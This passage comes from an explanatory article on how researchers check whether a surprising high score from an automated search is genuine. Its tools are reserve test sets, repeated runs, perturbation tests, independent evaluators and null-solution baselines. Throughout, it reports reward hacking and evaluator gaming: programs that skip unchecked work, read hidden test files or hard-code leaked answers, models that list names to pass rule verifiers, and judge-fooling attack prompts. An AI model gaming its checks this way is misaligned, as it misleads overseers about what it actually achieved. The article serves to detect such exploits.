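Testing on a small reserve of unused questions corrects the bias. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 reserved questions, the estimated gain was right on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to detect a gain of a few points, so they recommend using a few hundred questions for that.

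The reserve works only if it doesn't influence the search, as it does when a team sees a disappointing result, revises its method and checks the same reserve again. Revealing less information slows this down. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, so small changes reveal almost nothing.

### Repeated runs and random seeds

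Luck also affects comparisons between search methods. In reinforcement learning, the same method can get very different scores depending on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Gideoni and colleagues note that work published in 2018 showed how badly this undermined comparisons in the field.

Whether researchers may keep the best run depends on what they are claiming. A team that needs one good robot controller can train 20 and keep the best, as long as it scores that controller again on fresh trials. But the best of 20 runs is a poor guide to how the method will do on the next run. This distinction between a result and the method that produced it matters even when the evaluator is exact. If a search finds a better way to pack circles into a square, the packing is valid however many runs failed first, but one success does not show that the search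 method is better than other methods.

Studies of language-model search often report too few runs to support such comparisons. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers usually run a method once and sometimes up to three times. The paper instead ran three methods 40 times on each of five tasks. On CloudCast, the data-transfer task described earlier, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three methods from a single run but the highest when the best of 40 runs was kept.

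Each entry in the main tables of *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) is the best candidate from a single run, with no measure of variance. The paper advises readers to treat small margins cautiously. On CloudCast, its system's plan cost 618.0 and the closest rival's cost 618.4, a difference far too small to rank the methods from one run each. One reason researchers rely on single runs is that experiments are expensive. Gideoni and colleagues, who criticize weak comparisons, also ran their main competitor only once on each mathematical problem for this reason.

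Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared best results more fairly by giving each side the same number of chances at a lucky run. They ran a simple baseline 30 or 100 times, depending on the model, and each competing method five times. They then repeatedly drew five baseline runs at random and counted how often the best of them matched or beat the competitor's best of five. None of the 30 search setups was reliably best across 12 combinations of model and problem.

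### Exploits that score well every time

Re-evaluation with the same evaluator exposes luck but not exploits, because an exploit scores well every time. Oved and colleagues used a task in which a program must schedule database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The evaluator draws a random workload each time, so they re-scored the best program from each run to remove the effect of a lucky draw. One program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions and still scored 21,277, because the evaluator never checked whether any were missing. The best program that scheduled all 300 scored 4,386.

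Running a search more times gives a better estimate of how much luck affects the results, but also makes exploits more likely to appear. Two of the 40 runs of one method produced this exploit, so a three-run study would have had about a 15% chance of producing it.

Oved, Pony and colleagues later reran the programs and counted the scheduled transactions (*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, 2026). Before they excluded incomplete schedules, that method's best score was 5.06 times that of programs the language model had written independently, without evolution. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.02. They also found a CloudCast program that supplied its own network data, which the simulator used to calculate the cost. Rerunning it gave the same low cost, and they caught it only by comparing its data with the real network.

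## Changing the evaluator slightly to see whether the result survives

An exploit that scores well on every rerun may still fail when the evaluator changes. Many exploits depend on an incidental detail that a genuine solution doesn't need, such as the length of a simulator's time step. In a perturbation test, researchers change such a detail slightly and see how far the candidate's score falls.

### Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots

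Physics simulators advance in small time steps, and each step introduces a small error. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and rewarded some of them for swimming. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that the speeds and forces at the start of a step stay the same until its end. This worked well for typical movements, but with fast ones the errors accumulated and created energy from nothing.

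A weight on a frictionless spring shows why twitching paid. Its energy should stay constant, but at every step Euler's method multiplies it by

1 + (*ωh*)²,

where *h* is the length of the step in seconds and *ω* is the rate of oscillation in radians per second. Over ten simulated seconds, the energy grows by these factors:

| Time step | Slow movement (*ω* = 1) | Fast movement (*ω* = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
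| 0.01 seconds | 1.11 | 21,000 |
| 0.005 seconds | 1.05 | 150 |

In Sims's simulated water, drag would have absorbed some of the extra energy. Halving the time step should still have slowed the twitching creatures sharply, while making little difference to a creature that swam with slow strokes.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robots free energy that they used to vibrate across the ground.

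Halving the time step would have exposed this exploit too. A cell falling at a given speed would sink at most half as far into the ground between collision checks. If the upward push is proportional to the depth, the energy from each bounce would then fall to at most a quarter. The researchers would have had to set the step by hand for this test, since the simulator otherwise chose it from the number of cells. They repaired the simulator by increasing the damping at the ground, raising the minimum robot size and changing the step calculation.

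Language-model searches exploit the same sort of flaw. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more sunlight over a day than a flat panel. A simulator traced rays of light to calculate which panels shaded others. Some high-scoring designs consisted of slivers and gaps less than a millimeter wide. The simulator failed to register these as solid, so in the simulation the same light could reach several stacked panels. Moving each panel by a few millimeters would hardly affect a genuine design in a space 20 meters wide, but it should ruin a design that needs such tiny gaps.

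Changing the evaluator exposes a flaw only if the change affects that flaw. Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error that threw them into the air when they knocked two corners of their own bodies together. The error was in the collision code, so it might have persisted at any time step.

### Choosing the change and measuring the drop

Researchers first choose a change that shouldn't stop a genuine solution from working. In a simulator, they might shorten the time step, change the friction slightly, make the sensors noisier or randomize the starting position. They might test a program with a stricter numerical tolerance, or ask a language model the same question in different words.

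Before changing the evaluator, researchers should score the winner again under the original conditions, because a lucky winner's score will probably fall on any new sample. Then they make the change and rescore both the winner and several ordinary solutions to the same problem. The ordinary solutions' scores show how much harder the change makes the task. If the winner keeps a share *w* of its score and the ordinary solutions keep a share *o*, a ratio *w*/*o* near 1 means that the change affected the winner no more than the others, and a ratio near 0 means that the winner depended on whatever changed.

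The change also has to be large enough to stand out from the simulator's own numerical errors. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) describes a case in which errors from the standard time step disturbed a simulated system's energy more than a 30% error in a physical parameter did. Errors that large could hide the effect of a small change in friction. According to the paper, comparing movements over long periods is also risky. Tiny differences can grow until two simulations end far apart, which can be mistaken for a change in the physics. Comparing average scores over many trials is safer than comparing individual paths.

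Some changes remove an accidental pattern. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. The best networks ignored most of what they sensed, including which object was in front of them. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could choose correctly by reversing its most recent result. The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order of the objects.

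### Jakobi's use of noise

Researchers can also vary the evaluator throughout the search, so that exploits rarely score well. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) with the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They simulated the robot with different amounts of noise, evolved controllers to avoid obstacles and seek light, and then ran the controllers on the real robot. Its behavior matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was realistic.

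Nick Jakobi turned this into a general method in his 1997 paper *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*. He separated the real-world features that a behavior needs from features that exist only because of how the simulation was built. The simulation-only features should vary randomly between trials, so that a controller relying on them performs unreliably. The real features should also vary slightly, so that controllers become tolerant of small inaccuracies. Changing the settings between trials matters because noise within a trial can average out, and a controller could then rely on the average.

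Suppose an exploit adds 50 points under one setting in ten and subtracts 20 under the other nine. It lowers the average score by 13 points, so evolution will tend to discard it. But if it has no effect under the other nine settings, it raises the average by 5 points and may persist. Scoring each controller by its worst trial would remove that advantage.

The method doesn't require an accurate simulation of everything. Jakobi later used a deliberately minimal simulation to evolve a controller for an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors, and the controller also worked on the real robot.

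### Randomly repeated actions in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, which researchers use to test learning algorithms on Atari games, was originally deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same game. An algorithm could therefore memorize a successful sequence of actions without learning to respond to the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program they called the Brute. They compared it with two learning algorithms before and after adding sticky actions, a rule that gives each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one.

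| Algorithm | Asterix, deterministic | Asterix, sticky actions | Beam Rider, deterministic | Beam Rider, sticky actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Brute | 6,909 | 308 | 1,132 | 428 |
| Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST | 4,173 | 3,411 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| DQN | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

On Asterix, the Brute kept 4% of its score, while the other two kept 82% and 89%. This is what to expect from a memorized sequence, which can't adjust to a late move as a player who watches the screen can. If ten actions must each happen exactly on time, and each has a 75% chance of doing so, the whole sequence works only 6% of the time.

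The Brute had the lowest score of the three on Beam Rider even before the change, so a check for unusually high scores would not have flagged it. After the change, it kept 38% of its score, while the other two kept 88% and 97%.

*Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a software framework for reinforcement learning, reports that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of two ordinary game-playing algorithms, DQN and the later Rainbow, but didn't change which was better. Rainbow's score appeared to rise on Space Invaders. So a modest fall in score is poor evidence that an algorithm has merely memorized a game.

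### A controller trained inside a learned model of Doom

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber added randomness to an evaluator that was a neural network. In *World Models* (2018), they trained a network to imitate a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained a controller entirely inside the imitation. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to a limit of 2,100. At each step the network predicted a range of possible next moments and drew one at random. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the draw was.

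They trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature, 0.10, survived almost to the time limit in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than a player moving at random, which averaged 210. It had found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting and sometimes made a forming fireball vanish. Raising the temperature made the model more random and these tricks unreliable. The controller trained at 1.15 scored less than half as much in the model as the one trained at 0.10, but more than five times as much in the real game. At 1.30 the real score fell again, perhaps because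 the model had become too unpredictable to learn from.

Because each controller was trained at the temperature shown, these results measure how randomness affects the search. A perturbation test would instead take the controller trained at 0.10 and score it at 1.15 without retraining. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that agents that do well at higher temperatures generally do better in the normal game, which suggests such a test would be informative.

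### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

Noise lowers most scores a little, so researchers have to decide how large a drop is suspicious. A change that leaves the task exactly equivalent avoids this problem. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that explained the directions, such as "trains with a red car go east." An evaluator that checks only whether the rule is right about every listed train will also accept a useless list, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west."

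The isomorphic perturbation test renames every train and car but leaves the colors and other properties alone, then checks the same answer again. An answer that gives a rule about red cars still passes, but one that lists the old names fails. The test needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models whose internals they cannot examine.

GPT-5 nano gave answers that passed the first check but failed the second on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, while GPT-5 did so on 4. For GPT-5 mini, the number rose from zero at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. In some answers, the list was disguised as a rule, such as that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars. None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without automatically checked rewards produced such answers. Two versions of OLMo 3 trained with these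 rewards also produced none, but OLMo 3.1, which had more of this training, produced 13.

They also trained two copies of a smaller model, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed version. In the first copy, the two scores separated after about 250 training steps and were about 3.5 points apart, out of a possible 10, after 500. In the second copy, the scores stayed together. This shows that the original check can teach a model to list names, but it doesn't show that the second copy took no shortcuts. A model could still list the trains by identifying each one from its unusual combination of cars, and this would survive any renaming. Researchers would need to test the model on new trains to catch it.

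### Detection figures for evaluator stress tests

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested a system that combined six anomaly detectors, which looked for signs such as extreme scores, unusual sequences of actions and sudden changes in reward. On 2,156 episodes that three experts had labeled, 78.4% of the episodes the system flagged were exploits (its precision), and it flagged 81.7% of all the exploits (its recall). None of the detectors changed the evaluator and rescored the result, so these figures probably don't measure how well perturbation tests detect exploits.

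In January 2026, the researchers revised the paper and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. An evaluator stress test makes controlled changes to separate real improvement from sensitivity to flaws in the evaluator. The revision reports the same 78.4% and 81.7% for reinforcement learning, but the original system produced those figures without a perturbation test, so they are not good evidence of how well a perturbation test works.

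Two of the six original detectors compared the reward with a separate measure of the true objective, and removing either of those detectors hurt performance more than removing any of the other four. Researchers with a surprising result often lack such a measure, and if they do have one, they can use it to score the result.

### Robust exploits and fragile discoveries

A high score that survives every perturbation can still come from an exploit if the objective is flawed. Before finding the slivers, Brenner and colleagues' search produced solar designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, with panels floating in the air. The scoring code didn't require anything to hold them up, so a finer simulation would have given them much the same score. A coding agent found the problem and proposed requiring every panel to connect to the ground. Similarly, the agent that circled for points in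 the boat-racing game CoastRunners instead of finishing the race did not rely on a fragile bug.

Some exploits survive changes to the evaluator, which limits how much passing the test can prove. Suppose a share *r* of exploits come from a wrong objective and pass as often as genuine discoveries. Passing then multiplies the odds that a result is genuine by at most 1/*r*, even if the test catches every other exploit. In Shihab and colleagues' expert-labeled episodes, 71% of exploits either followed the literal reward against its intent or pursued a poor substitute for the true goal. With *r* = 0.71, the multiplier is at most about 1.4. The share may differ elsewhere, partly because the researchers built three of their 15 environments to provoke exploits.

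A genuine discovery can also fail the test. Adrian Thompson's evolved electronic circuit worked, but only within a narrow range of temperatures. Optimization tends to produce fragile solutions because it uses up any margin that doesn't improve the score. In the best packing of circles into a square, for example, many circles touch. A stricter evaluator that requires a gap of one millionth of the square's width between circles will reject this packing, even though the packing is correct.

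Researchers can often resolve such cases by letting the optimizer adjust the solution to the changed evaluator. Shrinking every circle very slightly restores the required gaps and barely lowers the score, so a genuine record set by a comfortable margin remains a record. If the original score depended on overlaps that the first evaluator had tolerated, removing them may erase the whole improvement. Similarly, with a shorter time step, Sims's twitching swimmers could not recover all the energy that the longer step had supplied, however they adjusted the twitch.

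## Scoring the result with an independent evaluator

An independent evaluator gives researchers stronger evidence than a perturbation test because it doesn't share the original evaluator's mistakes in the objective. A perturbation test changes one detail of the original evaluator and keeps the rest, including any such mistakes.

### Why a second evaluator is stronger evidence

Suppose that each evaluator's score is a candidate's true value plus an error. A search for high scores favors candidates that the first evaluator overrates, but it has no reason to favor candidates that the second one overrates. If both sets of errors follow normal distributions with the same spread and have a correlation of *ρ*, and the first evaluator overrates the winner by *e*, then the second overrates it on average by

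*ρe*.

If the two evaluators' errors are uncorrelated, the second score is right on average, no matter how badly the search distorted the first. With a correlation of 0.9, a winner scored 10 points too high by the first evaluator is scored 9 points too high by the second, and the one-point difference looks like noise. A slightly perturbed evaluator is like the highly correlated case because it is still mostly the original evaluator.

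To make the two evaluators less likely to share errors, researchers can use different data, code and assumptions. Different code alone may not be enough, because if two teams write separate simulators that leave out the same force, the same impossible design will pass both. For an antenna or a protein, a laboratory measurement avoids the simulators' assumptions. Researchers also have to keep the second evaluator out of the search, since an optimizer that receives information from it can start to exploit it too.

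### Control scores in molecule design

Drug designers often use an optimizer to search for molecules that a trained model predicts will act on a particular protein. Philipp Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether these searches exploit the model. They took public data on molecules tested against three proteins, called EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. They split each dataset into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules and trained three models:

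| Score | Training data | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimization score | First half | Guides the search |
| Model control score | First half, with another random seed | Reveals quirks of one particular model |
| Data control score | Second half | Reveals quirks of the training data |

Each model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. The three models were about equally accurate, so Renz and colleagues expected a truly active molecule to score well on all of them.

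Renz and colleagues ran three optimizers ten times on each protein. The optimization score rose well above both control scores, and the data control score sometimes fell while the optimization score was still climbing. Heidenreich's *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* reports that the optimization score's gap with the data control score was the larger of the two. This makes sense because changing the seed doesn't remove accidents in the training data, such as a chemical fragment that happens to be common among the active molecules in the first half. Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimizers were exploiting such quirks, and they recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

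Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, objected that the models' scores might differ just as much for molecules that no optimizer had designed. They set aside 10% of each dataset, trained the models on the rest and compared their scores on the unused molecules, adding similar variants to reduce noise. Among the molecules with the highest optimization scores, the data control score differed from the optimization score by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For EGFR, even molecules with optimization scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had data control scores below 0.2. This looks like the optimizer's curse again, since choosing the molecules that score highest on one model tends to select those whose scores are too high.

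They then estimated how large a gap to expect during a search. For each score the optimizer reached, they randomly drew control scores from unused molecules with similar optimization scores. They took the range containing 95% of these draws as the expected range, and the control scores from the actual search did not fall below it. The gap was therefore not evidence that the optimizers had found special weaknesses in the model.

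The disagreement probably came from the small datasets. The EGFR data contained 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each of Renz's models for that protein learned from about 20 active molecules. Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks on which the models agreed from the start. In one, they split similar molecules evenly between the halves, and in the other, they used larger forests with less finely divided trees. When they started the searches from the unused molecules, the gap almost disappeared.

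The objection matters more for explaining the gap than for judging any one molecule. If a molecule scores 0.6 on one model and 0.2 on an equally good one, nobody has much reason to think it is active, whatever caused the difference. But to attribute the gap to the optimizer, researchers need to compare it with the gap for ordinary candidates that have the same score. They can't do this for a candidate that outscores every ordinary one, as a surprising discovery often does.

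Agreement between the scores was also weak evidence of a useful drug. On the tasks where the control scores stayed close to the optimized score, some searches still produced molecules with repeated rings and unusual chains that a chemist would reject. All three models used the same description of molecules, and none measured whether a molecule was stable or could be made. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025) recommends checking with methods that work on a different principle. For example, a generator optimizing a quick estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein may add long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein's surface. Researchers can check the result by simulating how the atoms move and how strongly the molecule binds.

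Because Renz's stopping rule uses the control score to decide when to stop, that score is no longer an unbiased measure of the final result, so researchers need a third evaluator. With 40 active molecules, there may be too little data to train one.

### AlphaEvolve's verifiers

In mathematics, the evaluator can sometimes be exact. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solutions to several of them, but it also found loopholes in the verifiers, the programs that scored its constructions. Some verifiers tested a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

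As an example of the first loophole, suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at every multiple of 0.001. The function cos(2000*πx*) equals 1 at all of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes. Testing more points would catch this function, but if the search continued, it could find another that passes at the new points.

A conservative check rules out all such functions. Suppose that the function's slope is never steeper than *L* and that the test points are a distance *h* apart. No location is farther than *h*/2 from a test point, so the function can't drop by more than *Lh*/2 in between. If its value at every test point is above

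*Lh*/2,

it must be positive everywhere. For the cosine, *L* is about 6,283 and the required value is 3.14, so it fails. The check can also reject a valid function that comes close to zero, but moving the test points closer together reduces this problem.

An exact check avoids the tradeoff. To verify a circle packing, for example, a program usually uses rounded decimals and tolerates tiny overlaps. If the solution gives every center and radius as a fraction, the program can instead use whole-number arithmetic to test, for each pair of circles, whether

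(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² ≥ (*r*₁ + *r*₂)².

Sometimes a verifier can try every input, and it then needs no tolerance. For example, a multiplexer (a circuit that selects one of several signals) with 11 input wires has only 2,048 possible inputs.

Checking individual cases exactly still doesn't prove a general formula. Georgiev and colleagues faced this problem with Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a grid that contain a line in every direction. The aim is to use as few points as possible. For a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, AlphaEvolve found a construction of size

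*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

for every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. When *p* is 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. AlphaEvolve had been able to test its construction only on particular primes. Deep Think, another Google AI system, wrote general proofs of such size formulas, and the researchers compared the formulas with the sizes they had recorded for several primes. Counting points and deriving a formula are different enough that a mistake in one would probably produce a mismatch. In one case, they also used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

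In four dimensions, Deep Think's formula was only approximate, so comparing it with exact counts would have proved little. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked it by hand.

Closing known loopholes in advance doesn't eliminate exploits. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. A language model checked for known loopholes before the experiments began, but exploits remained common. One program created its own type of list and redefined its "length". Some mathematicians added a separate count of broken constraints, but this second measure helps only if it doesn't rely on the same altered list. A verifier can avoid the problem by accepting only plain numbers and counting them itself.

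### What a proof in Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, unless the kernel itself has a bug. This holds no matter who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came first. Even a million attempts to prove a false theorem should produce no proof that the kernel accepts, whereas that many attempts against a noisy evaluator would almost certainly produce a candidate that wins by luck.

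The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a paper may therefore mean something different in Lean. A theorem can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other. An optimizer rewarded for proving statements can exploit such mistakes, just as it can exploit a bug in a simulator.

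Someone therefore has to check that the formal statement, including every definition it uses, matches the intended one, and see which axioms the proof relies on. This is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, researchers had several ways to check a very surprising result about 3-SAT. This is the computer science problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Exhaustive search may have to try all 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some fixed *δ* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*δn*</sup> steps in the worst case.

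On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

exp(*n*/√log *n*).

The exponent becomes a smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. For any fixed *δ*, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2<sup>*δn*</sup> steps, contradicting the hypothesis.

The evidence for this had to come from proofs, because nobody could have confirmed it by running the algorithm. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the version with the announced running time is an exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables. Any practical speed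 test would have shown no improvement, which would have led researchers to wrongly reject the discovery.

OpenAI published a Lean proof with its paper. The formal statement needed careful reading because it had to define what counts as one step of computation. If arithmetic on numbers of any length counted as one step, a program could pack a vast number of cases into one number and process them together. Szeider compared the statement with the intended result and found it correct, but it gives a slower running time than the one OpenAI had announced. That running time still grows more slowly than 2<sup>*δn*</sup> for every fixed *δ*, so the Lean proof refutes the hypothesis. The Lean proof doesn't cover the faster time, which depends on the proof in the paper.

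Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Anthropic also produced a Lean proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that AI models wrote the Lean proof and other copies of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared it with the printed version. Using copies weakens this comparison, because copies of one model may misread a definition in the same way, but it doesn't weaken the Lean kernel's check of the proof.

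Such a misreading would not explain why OpenAI reached the same conclusion. By November 1, Impagliazzo and Paturi were also reviewing OpenAI's results, according to Voss. Because they know what their hypothesis was meant to say, they can judge whether the formal definitions match it, which a second run of Lean could not do.

### Blind spots that evaluators share

Adding evaluators helps much less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two independent evaluators are each as accurate as the billing audit described earlier, passing 95% of real gains and 1% of bugs. A result that passes both has its odds of being genuine multiplied by 95 × 95, or 9,025. Now suppose 10% of exploits pass both evaluators because of a shared blind spot, and the other 90% pass each evaluator 1% of the time. Passing the first evaluator then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.109, or about 8.7, and passing both multiplies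 them by about 9.0.

Language models that judge other language models are likely to have such blind spots. Rainbow Teaming, a method that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. One model rewrites the prompts, the target model answers them, and a third model judges the answers. Some of the odd prompts fooled both the target and the judge, so the judge's verdict was poor evidence that those attacks had worked.

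Asking the same judge again would probably give the same wrong verdict, and a closely related model might make the same mistake. A person who reads a random sample of the high-scoring answers is a more independent check. The sample should include answers on which all the models agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss every mistake the models share.

### Leaks between the evaluator and the search

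An evaluator can lose its independence during the search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found this in a task from earlier research, in which a program must spread a computing workload evenly across processors. The evaluator scores the program's plan on the next recorded workload, which the program is supposed to predict without seeing.

The coding agent that ran the search could not open the file of future workloads, but the programs it submitted ran in an environment where they could. Programs that read the file raised the score for balance from 0.25 to 0.44. The researchers tried blocking certain words in the code, but programs could still read the file.

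The feedback also leaked the test inputs. The evaluator used the same workloads in the same order every time, and the agent received whatever its programs printed. Some programs printed their inputs, and later ones contained answers prepared for those inputs. In the strongest run, this raised the overall score by about 31%, from 0.153, the best legitimate result, to 0.201. That increase could easily be mistaken for a better algorithm, and rerunning the program on the same workloads would have reproduced the gain.

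Scoring the winner on a new workload would have exposed the prepared answers, but not a program that reads the future from a file, unless the researchers also kept the new file out of its reach. Farahbakhsh and colleagues blocked both exploits by giving programs only the inputs they were supposed to have and by no longer returning printed output or error messages to the search. They also ran the submitted code separately from the scoring code and passed only the proposed solution between them.

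The scores still carry some information about the hidden workloads, so a search can adapt to those workloads, as the prompt searches described earlier adapted to their 16 questions. The final score therefore has to come from workloads that were not used in the search.

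## Testing the evaluator with empty, constant and trivial solutions

Researchers gave GenProg, the program-repair system described earlier, a faulty sorting program to fix. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

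The researchers could have found this gap before the search by submitting an empty list as a null solution. If a null solution scores well, a high score from that evaluator is poor evidence that a candidate works.

Different null solutions reveal different gaps in an evaluator. A correct sorting program puts the numbers in order and keeps all of them. A program that returns an empty list or a constant list such as 1, 2, 3 meets only the first condition, and one that returns its input unchanged meets only the second. GenProg's evaluator would have rejected all three if it had checked both the order of the output and whether it contained the same numbers as the input.

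### Trivial outputs that outscore the correct answer

In October 2026, Farahbakhsh and colleagues reported similar gaps in evaluators taken from earlier research. In one task, a program has to remove noise from a signal. The evaluator rewarded outputs that were smooth and closely matched the shape of the clean signal, but it never checked their length. One program returned only two samples. Two points always lie on a straight line, so this output never changed direction and had an almost perfect correlation with the clean signal. It scored 0.9259, while the clean signal itself scores 0.727.

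Checking the length ruled out the two-sample output but left a second problem. The metric penalizes the clean signal for its own oscillations, so an output that is too smooth can still score higher than the clean signal. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the metric so that they could compare their scores with earlier work. Under the corrected evaluator, the five search systems they compared scored between 0.7286 and 0.7948, all above the clean signal's score. A higher score may only mean a smoother output, so it doesn't show which system recovered the signal best.

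In another task, a program rearranges a table so that a language model can process it with less computation. The model can reuse earlier work when a row begins with the same text as the row before. The evaluator did not check that the output contained the original rows. One program discarded the table and returned a single long row repeatedly, which let the model reuse its work for every row after the first. This scored 0.994, compared with 0.737 for the best legitimate rearrangement the researchers found. They now compare each output's shape and contents with the original data before scoring it.

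### Agents that do nothing

Null solutions can also pass some tasks in benchmarks for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, where agents handle requests from the customers of an airline and a shop. It passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

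Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. For these requests, the evaluator checked only that the database had not changed, which is also what happens if the agent never responds. Since the GPT-4o agent scored below 38%, it must have failed some tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing. Its score is also little evidence of how it did on the other 62% of the tasks, because it could have completed more than half of them or none.

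Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replied with everything in the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because some tasks required only that the reply contain a particular piece of text. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks. The correct answer to some of them was "N/A", and the language model that judged the replies accepted an empty reply.

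An agent may submit an empty solution without trying to exploit anything. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. In one run on WildClawBench, an agent was asked to summarize a book chapter but stopped after reading it, without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check flagged the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring code still gave it full marks.

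### Answers that ignore part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a program run without information it should need. If it does well, the remaining input must contain clues to the answer.

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, in which a program reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It chose the right answer for about 67% of the SNLI dataset and 53% of MultiNLI, although guessing would be right about a third of the time. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording, often using words such as "nobody" to contradict the premise. That year, Adam Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets, and on several of them the classifiers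 did better than always giving the most common answer.

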